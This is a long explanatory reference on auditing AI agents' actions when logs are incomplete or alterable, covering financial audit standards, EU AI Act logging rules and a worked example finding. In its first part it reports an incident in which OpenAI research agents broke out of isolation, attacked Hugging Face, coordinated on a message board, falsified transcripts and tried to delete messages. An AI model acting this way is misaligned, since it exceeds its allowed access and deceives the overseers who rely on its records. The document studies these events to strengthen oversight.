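Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is a reasonable best estimate, but with one failure in 100, the share from unknown agents could be as high as about 5%. Some transcripts also end too early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset, so the researchers estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of activity on the board.

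Both figures describe only agents that used the board. OpenAI's second search would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The message test would have missed it too, because the agent would have written no messages. The first set of transcripts might include such an agent, since OpenAI chose that set partly by looking for mentions of Hugging Face. About 100 of its transcripts were not in the second set.

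Shared identities added to the difficulty. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the internal server that supplied their software. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the researchers still had to rely on transcripts to identify who wrote what.

They also had to reconstruct the time of each action, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. Agents sometimes checked a clock, and the researchers estimated the times of the actions in between. When they hid a known time and tried to predict it, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, which makes this test too easy. An auditor could use such times to establish that an agent was active on the afternoon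 of 11 July, but would need better evidence to match a particular action to a single line in Hugging Face's log.

### Records that the agents could alter

Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in what appeared to be small tests. The researchers looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that skilful falsification might leave no trace. Their search also missed at least one agent that they already knew had falsified part of a transcript.

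If an agent can write to a record, an auditor needs to check it against a record that the agent can't reach. Hugging Face's logs partly corroborate OpenAI's transcripts. For example, Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. But the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems too, so logs that either company had already copied to a separate system would be stronger evidence. The researchers' two main sources, the transcripts and the messages, both came from OpenAI, so the researchers could not check the transcripts line by line against an outside log.

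OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the researchers found false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, but neither document shows whether they do. The two documents came out on the same day, and the researchers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

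### Relying on a model to read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, far more than three people could read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers checked samples by hand but often had to trust the agents' analysis.

The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

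The choice of model created another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, and the second set included 122 transcripts of its own runs. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

This affects some findings more than others. If the model attributes a message to a particular agent, a person can open the transcript and check. Claims about what hundreds of agents wanted are much harder to check, and they can depend on how the researchers phrase the question. By a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

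Hugging Face also relied on a model, for the same reason. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The two investigations used models from different developers, which makes them less likely to share mistakes. Their agreement on points such as the dates of the attack is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol would be.

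### Were the terms too narrow?

METR's own standard is the best argument against calling this a full independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that in late July METR argued that outside experts should have broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the researchers could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and they had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves.

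Their seven agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how much damage was done, or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the researchers' private report. It also removed details of how it had trained the research model and part of the method for estimating how much activity the resets had erased. The missing part of the method matters to an auditor because outsiders can't check the estimate without it.

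Wijk and colleagues also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and editing.

They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice when they reported gaps in the data. The researchers could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledging it, and they wrote that it had not. They call the exercise an excellent precedent.

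OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. It said that its own researchers couldn't use the research model either, since it had deactivated the model after the incident. When the researchers asked for fuller data on 3 August, OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time. It supplied the larger set less than two weeks later.

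A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

The criticism is strongest on causes. The researchers could not establish why the agents behaved as they did without studying their training, and they don't claim to. The criticism is weaker on the events of 8 to 13 July, because the researchers tested how complete their data was and got OpenAI to fill most of the gaps.

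### Which findings depend on the unseen period

OpenAI's report covers events before and after the investigators' observation window. It describes the agents first using a message board during training runs in May, and a further compromise of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The outside researchers did not confirm either event.

| Finding | Could records from outside the window change it? |
| --- | --- |
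| OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion | No. Both companies' records and the transcripts support it |
| Hundreds of agents took part | Very unlikely, though the figure of 700 relies on a model's classifications |
| Some agents knew that the attack was outside their task | No. Their recorded reasoning shows it |
| Agents falsified some transcripts | No |
| No agent managed to rewrite earlier parts of a transcript | Yes. Agents gained more access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July |
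| The behaviour first appeared in May | Yes. This rests on OpenAI's account alone |

The unseen period also affects the evidence from inside the window. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages between 7 and 13 July, apparently without success, but had no transcripts from the following week. If an agent deleted messages on 19 July, the test of 100 random messages would not have revealed it, because the sample could include only messages that remained.

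## Evidence standards an auditor can apply

Financial auditors have long worked with incomplete records. Their standards cover how much evidence a conclusion needs, how to test data that the audited company produced, and what to report when records no longer exist.

### Enough evidence of the right kind

International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which many countries use, requires "sufficient appropriate" evidence. So does AS 1105, the equivalent standard of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability. According to ISA 500, gathering more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

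Suppose the example company's auditor wants to know whether "supplier-data" changes bank details only after an approval. If the log omits approvals, the auditor can't use it to answer that question, even though it contains 900 runs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and similarly concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

Relevance also depends on where a test starts. If the auditor picks 25 tool calls from the agent's log and looks up each one in the accounting system, the test shows whether the logged changes happened, but it can't reveal changes missing from the log. To find those, the auditor has to pick 25 changes from the accounting system and look for the matching tool calls.

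Both standards treat evidence from an independent outsider as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. For a change to a supplier's bank details, a letter from the supplier would therefore rank high, followed by the auditor's own search of the accounting system and then by a spreadsheet from the finance department. The agent's closing message that it has updated the account would rank last.

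### Testing a list that the company prepared

The auditor asks for a list of every bank change that agents made between July and September, and the finance department sends a spreadsheet with 52 rows. AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether such information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that are supposed to make it so. Here the auditor could do four things:

- Read the query that produced the list. If it selected only the user svc-finance, the list omits agents that run on employees' logins.
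- Compare the number of rows with the accounting system's own total for the same dates, in the same time zone.
- Check whether the export stopped at a maximum number of rows.
- Take a few bank changes from another source, such as suppliers' emails, and look for them in the list.

The outside researchers at OpenAI made a similar check when they compared a random sample of messages with the transcripts they had received.

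Retention settings need the same kind of test. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can check both by asking for the logs of one particular run from the oldest day still within the retention period.

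For audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, an amendment to AS 1105 covers outside information that reaches the auditor through the company. The auditor must understand where the information came from and test either whether the company modified it or the controls over how the company received and stored it. A model provider's log that the company downloaded and forwarded falls under this rule. The log would be more reliable if the provider sent it directly to the auditor.

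### Reporting on missing evidence

If an auditor can't obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, the audit has a scope limitation. This can happen because the company lost the records, the auditor arrived too late, or management refused access. There is no limitation if another procedure supplies the evidence. For example, if a chat application's log is gone but the company keeps a reliable archive of the approval emails it sent, the auditor can use the archive.

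ISA 705 sets out the opinions below. The auditor chooses between them based on whether the problem is material, meaning it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the report, and whether it is pervasive, meaning roughly that it isn't confined to one part of what the auditor examined. The examples are invented.

| | Material, but confined | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evidence establishes a problem | Qualified opinion. One agent made three unapproved bank changes, and the rest of its work was sound | Adverse opinion. Agents throughout finance routinely skipped approvals |
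| The evidence is missing | Qualified opinion. The approval log has a gap of four days | Disclaimer of opinion. No approval log exists for the year |

These opinions concern financial statements, and an audit of agents needn't use their names, but the distinction between the two rows is useful. An auditor who finds no approval log has grounds for neither an adverse opinion nor a clean one.

Materiality is harder to carry over from financial auditing. A financial auditor can accept small errors that don't distort the accounts, but an auditor who is asked whether any agent redirected a payment can't ignore a redirected payment because it was small. The company and the auditor should agree beforehand which actions matter even if they happen only once and involve little money.

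### A date or a period

Software vendors commonly give customers SOC 2 reports as evidence of good security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the vendor's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

An auditor of agents needs both an inventory and a log. The inventory describes a single date, like a Type 1 report, while the log covers a period, like a Type 2 report.

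If the event that triggers a control didn't occur during the period, auditors who write Type 2 reports also state this and say that they therefore couldn't test the control. An auditor could do the same for the agent that stops payments to insolvent suppliers, and accurately write, "No supplier became insolvent, so the agent did not run and we did not test it." Writing "No exceptions noted" would wrongly suggest that the auditor had tested the agent.

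A vendor's SOC 2 report may leave out the controls of companies the vendor depends on. If a company buys an agent from a vendor that uses another firm's model, the auditor has to check whether the report covers the model provider's logs before relying on it for assurance about those logs.

### What the rules require in October 2026

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants. The agents that maintain the example company's supplier data probably fall outside this category, but each company has to classify its own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's provider to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets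 the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them shortly before then.

PCI DSS is a security standard that the payment card industry imposes by contract. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard on logging in AI systems. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association, summarises the December 2025 draft.

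| Rule | Where and when it applies | Main duty | What it leaves open about dormant agents | What it leaves open about shared accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The system can log relevant events automatically | Requires no list of agents that didn't run | Names of people are compulsory only for remote biometric identification |
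| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Same systems and dates | Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | A yearly run can expire before the audit | Preserves whatever name the log contains, even a shared one |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirement 10.5.1 | Systems that handle card data, now | Keep audit logs for 12 months, the latest three immediately available | An agent that runs less than once a year can still be missing | Doesn't address them |
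| PCI DSS 4.0.1, requirements 8.2.2 and 8.6.1 | Same systems, with 8.6.1 mandatory since 31 March 2025 | Allow people to share accounts only in exceptional cases, with every action attributable to an individual | Doesn't address them | Aimed at people, so several agents on one account may escape it |
| NIST SP 800-53, control AU-11 | US federal systems, now | Keep audit records for a period that the organisation sets | The period can be shorter than the time between runs | Doesn't address them |
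| NIST SP 800-53, control AU-10 | US federal systems with the highest security rating, now | Have irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions | Covers actions only | The organisation chooses which actions |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary, at final draft stage in June 2026 | Define what triggers a log entry, what it contains and who can read it | Sets no general retention period | Calls for user IDs only "where privacy permits" |

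The six-month minimum is short for agents that rarely run. Suppose the example company also has an agent that selects applicants for a trainee programme every January, which would probably make it a high-risk system. If the company keeps logs for exactly six months, it will delete the record of that run in July, and an auditor who arrives in September will not find it. The Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that a system that runs once a year needs more than a year of logs. But data protection law can shorten the period.

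A six-month retention period is even shorter compared with the time regulators have to act. The amending regulation gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some of these systems, five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and the logs that would settle the matter could be gone for the last four and a half years. The AI Office can order a company to retain data that the office considers necessary, but it has to know about the problem before the company deletes the records.

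The retention duties also cover only logs that a provider or deployer controls. If a separate firm runs the agents' gateway, the gateway's log may fall outside both articles. A system already in use before the new dates has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

PCI DSS comes closest to addressing dormant agents. Under requirement 8.2.6, companies must remove or disable user accounts that have been inactive for 90 days. Because the rule applies to accounts, it can miss a dormant agent that shares one. If the tax agent used svc-finance, the other agents would keep that account active all year, and the rule wouldn't catch that the tax agent hadn't run since January.

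The international standard alone won't settle these questions. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content, while a European standard, prEN 18229-1, relates it to the AI Act. Once the European standard is final and officially recognised, companies that follow it would be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the May draft of that standard, which the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, already lists the international standard as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so auditors should check whether its final text has appeared and whether it differs from the draft.

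### A scale for findings

None of these rules covers how to word a conclusion when the evidence supports only part of it. The scale below is this reference's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It has four findings for actions the auditor found and two for actions the auditor did not find.

| Finding | Minimum evidence | Not enough by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action occurred | A record from the system that the action changed, and a check that the record doesn't stem from some other event | The agent's statement that it acted |
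| A credential was used | The same record, with an account name that the system took from a credential it had verified | A name that the caller wrote into the request |
| A named agent acted | A match between the action and one agent's run or identity, and evidence that nobody else could have used that identity | The agent that usually takes such actions |
| A named person authorised it | A decision by an authenticated person that covers this particular action, made beforehand and logged where the agent can't alter it | The owner's name in a register, or a delegation token |
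| No such action was found within stated coverage | A search, and a statement of its sources, dates, event types, search terms and known gaps | The words "no exceptions noted" |
| The action is excluded | Proof that the action was impossible, or that it would have left a record which survived and which the search would have matched | A clean log, however long |

The evidence for the bank change to supplier 20417, described in the first section, can support the fourth finding. The accounting system recorded the action and the credential, and the agent's log has a matching tool call. If the chat application's log shows that an employee approved that account number for that supplier before 09:14, the auditor can also name that employee. An approval that said only "go ahead with the supplier updates" would not be enough, because it might not have covered this change.

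An auditor should assess separately which agent acted and which person approved the action, since the evidence may establish only one of them. For example, an employee may have approved a change that any of ten agents could have made, or a log may identify the agent beyond doubt but contain no approval.

Excluding an action is hard but possible. Suppose the auditor wants to exclude any change to supplier 20417's bank details in September. If the accounting system adds one to a version number every time anyone edits the record, and the version number was 14 on both 1 September and 30 September, then nobody edited the record in between, provided the auditor confirms that no one could reset the version number or write to the database directly. Finding the same account number on both dates would not be enough, because an agent could have changed it on the 10th and changed it back on the 12th.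 The auditor can also check permissions. If svc-finance had no right to edit suppliers during September, none of the ten agents could have made a change through that account, though one of them might have had another credential.

### What makes a finding stronger

A second source helps if it could have contradicted the first. Suppose the agent's software writes the name "payment-repair" into each request, the gateway copies the name into its log, and the accounting system copies it from the gateway. The auditor would have three matching records, but all of them depend on what the agent's software wrote. Job records from a separate system with different administrators would be better evidence than more copies.

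The agent should also be unable to reach the collector, the program that gathers the records. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI showed that this is a practical concern. One enhancement of NIST's AU-9 control is to store audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, combine a separate collector with signatures. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs, and their design is mainly for coding agents. It works as follows:

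1. A collector logs each session, including the prompts, the tool calls and their results. It can receive events from the agent's software, read the software's own transcript or sit between the agent and its model and tools.
2. When someone commits the finished code (saves it as a permanent version), the collector produces a statement about that commit. The statement lists the models, the tools and an accountable owner, along with any human reviewers.
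3. The statement contains a digest of each session log, a short code calculated from the log's contents. If anyone alters the log, the digest no longer matches.
4. The collector signs the statement with a key that the agent can't reach and stores it outside the agent's reach.
5. Before the code goes into use, a separate checkpoint verifies the signature, the commit and every digest, and blocks the code if anything is missing.

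The same design can cover work that doesn't produce code. In one of Kainan and Hershman's examples, the statement concerns a customer support case and includes the ticket number. The example company could produce a similar statement for each bank change.

At the last step, a checkpoint can stop an action because a record is missing, whereas an auditor who finds the gap months later can only report it. Kainan and Hershman state the principle as "absence is not a pass". Companies can easily get this wrong. GitHub, for instance, counts a required check as satisfied if it reports "skipped", so the evidence check has to report a failure when there is no evidence.

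Like any signed record, the statement may be incomplete, and Kainan and Hershman stress that a valid signature doesn't prove its claims are true. One of their sample logs describes an agent writing a new program file, yet the digest it gives for that file is the SHA-256 value for an empty file. The digest is no doubt a placeholder, but a signature over that log would still verify.

An auditor should also be careful with the names in a statement. The "owner" field is required, but for an unsupervised agent it contains the identity the agent runs as. In the example with a human in the loop, the owner and the reviewer are the same developer. Neither entry would satisfy the example company's rule that someone other than the requester must approve a bank change.

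Signed statements could reduce the retention problem. They are much smaller than transcripts, so a company could keep them for years and delete the transcripts after 90 days. The statements would still name the agent, the model and the tools. Once a transcript was deleted, its digest would be of little use unless someone had kept a copy of the transcript to compare it with. A signature also doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the statement.

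Kainan and Hershman describe a design but don't report using it. No one yet knows how often a collector would miss a session in a real company, and that rate matters more to an auditor than the strength of the signature.

### A sample finding

The unapproved change to supplier 31186 can now serve as an example. Suppose it took place on 18 August 2026 and the auditor searched the records at 9 a.m. on 1 October. The finding might read:

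> On 18 August 2026 at 16:42:10, someone or something used the account svc-finance to change the bank details of supplier 31186. We have established that the change happened, because the accounting system's log contains the old and new account numbers, and the supplier has told us that the new account does not belong to it. We have also established that the change broke the approval rule. The company accepts approvals only in its chat application, which numbers them in order. The numbers from 1 July to 18 August have no gaps, and none of these approvals concerns supplier 31186. The credential is established too, because the accounting system took the account name from a token that it had verified, and the identity system issued a token to svc-finance at 16:41:58. We have not established which agent, if any, made the change. Ten agents use svc-finance. If the job records are complete, they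 and that day's tool list narrow the ten to two, "supplier-data" and "payment-repair". The agents' software logged nothing that afternoon, and the model provider's stored responses expired on 17 September. We have not excluded an administrator or an outsider who held the credential. We have also not established which person, if any, was responsible, because we found nobody who requested or authorised the change.

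The coverage statement would accompany it:

> We examined the period from 1 July to 30 September 2026, using these sources:

| Source | Period covered | Not observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting system's log | 3 July to 30 September | 1 and 2 July, already deleted |
| Job records | 3 July to 30 September | Runs that an employee started by hand |
| Agents' software log | 1 August to 9 a.m. on 30 September | July, the afternoon of 18 August and most of 30 September |
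| Model provider's stored responses | 1 to 30 September | July and August, already deleted |
| Chat application's approvals | 1 July to 30 September | No known gaps |

> Eight of the 40 agents on the company's register have no run in the agents' software log. We did not test whether their triggers and credentials still work, so we cannot say whether they are dormant. The same applies to any agent missing from the register. We found no other unapproved bank change between 3 July and 30 September, but in a test the same search found 68 of 100 planted changes, so we cannot rule out others.

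The finding contains no claim that an AI agent made the change, although a hurried reader might infer this from the account's name. The past activity of the "supplier-data" agent is also not used to attribute the change to it.

The auditor can be sure that the approval rule was broken, even though the actor is unknown, because the approvals are numbered consecutively and the auditor can check that none is missing. The company can act on this finding immediately by stopping payments to the new account, removing both agents' access to the tool for changing bank details, and replacing the shared credential.

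The last figure in the coverage statement, the detection probability, is included so that readers don't take "found no other" to mean "there was no other". A company that left it out would be asking readers to assume that the search finds everything, when the company's own test showed otherwise.

### Whether most companies would fail

Few companies could meet the scale's requirements for every action. Many let agents share accounts, and in *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report that no existing approach they examined covers all five of their conditions for a sound audit. If an audit required a named agent and a named person for every action, auditors would usually have to issue a disclaimer, and managers would soon stop paying for audits from which they learned nothing.

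The scale avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have a single pass mark. An auditor who can establish the action and the credential reports those two findings and says that the agent is unknown. The requirements can also vary with the risk. AS 1105 follows the same principle, asking for more evidence where the risk of an error is greater, and Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds in their definition of auditability to each deployment. The example company might set these:

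| Action | Evidence the company must be able to produce |
| --- | --- |
| Look up one invoice | The action and the credential |
| Correct a supplier's phone number | The same, and the agent and run |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The same, the person who approved that account number, and a second source that the agent can't reach |
| Give an agent new permissions, or switch off a log | The same, with a system that refuses the action if it can't log it |

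"Supplier-data" and "payment-repair" together make about 200 bank changes a year. If an employee spends five minutes approving each one, approvals would take about 17 hours a year. Logging every tool call also adds little overhead, as Nian and colleagues showed with their own program.

Sorting actions by risk can miss theft by bulk reading. The thieves who used Drift's tokens mostly read data, which this table would put near the bottom. Copying a whole archive of support cases in three minutes is theft, even though reading one case is harmless. The thresholds therefore need to cover quantities as well as types of action, for example by treating any run that reads more than 500 customer records like a change of bank details.

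A company that sets its own thresholds has a reason to set them low. The auditor should obtain the thresholds before the audit begins, judge whether they are reasonable, and include them in the report.

Part of the objection still holds. No threshold will let the auditor determine which agent used svc-finance last August, and the company can't fix that afterwards. But the standard didn't cause this problem. A more lenient one would allow the auditor to name "supplier-data" on weak evidence, and the company might then repair the wrong agent.

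### Privacy

An agent's log may include what employees typed, the emails they asked the agent to summarise and when they worked. An employer could use a log intended for auditing agents to evaluate its staff. Customers and suppliers also appear in the logs, usually without knowing it.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, acknowledge that a full record of an agent's steps may expose sensitive data. They also cite earlier research in which record-keeping for accountability raised fears of surveillance and met resistance. Resistance would harm the audit too, because if employees move their work to unapproved agents to avoid the log, the company would know less than before.

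Shi and DiFranzo propose giving different people different views of the same record, all linked by one ID for the action. For the change to supplier 31186's bank details, a developer may need the full transcript and any errors. The auditor needs the permissions, the approvals and the version of the policy in force. The supplier needs to know only what changed, which company is responsible and how to get it corrected.

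An auditor who sees redacted logs can't tell whether the company removed only personal data. One solution is to let the auditor choose a few runs at random and compare the originals with the redacted versions, under supervision and without keeping copies.

Retention can differ by type of record too. The company might delete transcripts after 90 days but keep records of the action, the agent and the approval for a year or more. Kainan and Hershman argue that signed statements have an advantage because they preserve information after a company deletes a log for privacy reasons. But the statements include the logins or email addresses of the owner and reviewers, so they are also records about employees. Replacing these identifiers with staff numbers, and storing the key separately, would reduce the privacy risk and still let an auditor identify the owner and reviewers.

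Some conflicts between deletion rules and investigations will remain. If the law requires the company to delete a transcript after three months, investigators in the fourth month can't determine why the agent acted. The auditor should then report the deletion as lawful and the cause as unknown. Nian and colleagues similarly treat privacy as a limit on how an audit may collect and keep evidence.

### Prevention or reconstruction

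One view is that companies should spend their money on blocking harmful actions, and that better audit evidence is a distraction. A perfect log of the change to supplier 31186's bank details would not bring the money back. A system that refused unapproved changes to bank details would have prevented the loss, without anyone needing to know which agent was at fault.

Shi and DiFranzo's findings lend this some support. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and noted which safeguards each clearly described.

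| Clearly described | Documents, of 63 |
| --- | --- |
| How the agent's tools are controlled | 40 |
| Records for monitoring | 37 |
| Where someone can stop the agent | 6 |
| Whether an independent party checks the result | 4 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge it | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo argue that watching an agent can become a substitute for holding anyone to account. Their count of safeguards covers only what the documents make public, and they chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so it doesn't show how common these safeguards are inside companies. Still, it suggests that developers have paid much more attention to recording actions than to stopping or correcting them.

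If the example company could adopt only one measure, it should probably require approval for bank changes rather than keep transcripts longer. Shi and DiFranzo recommend such checks before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. They also warn against requiring approval for everything, because people who get constant requests start approving them without reading them.

But prevention depends on much of the same evidence. To refuse unapproved bank changes, the accounting system has to establish who approved each change, whether that person had the authority and whether the approval covers that account number. Logging those facts then takes little extra work. Nian and colleagues also point out that a system can both observe an action and create a protected record of it only at the moment of enforcement.

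Prevention also fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents got around their isolation. Without transcripts, OpenAI could not have worked out how they did it or which systems to repair. Someone also has to test controls that appear to work. If a company has seen no unapproved bank changes since it introduced approvals, the control may be effective, or an agent may be reaching the accounting system by another route. An auditor can tell which is true only from a record that doesn't depend on the approval system.
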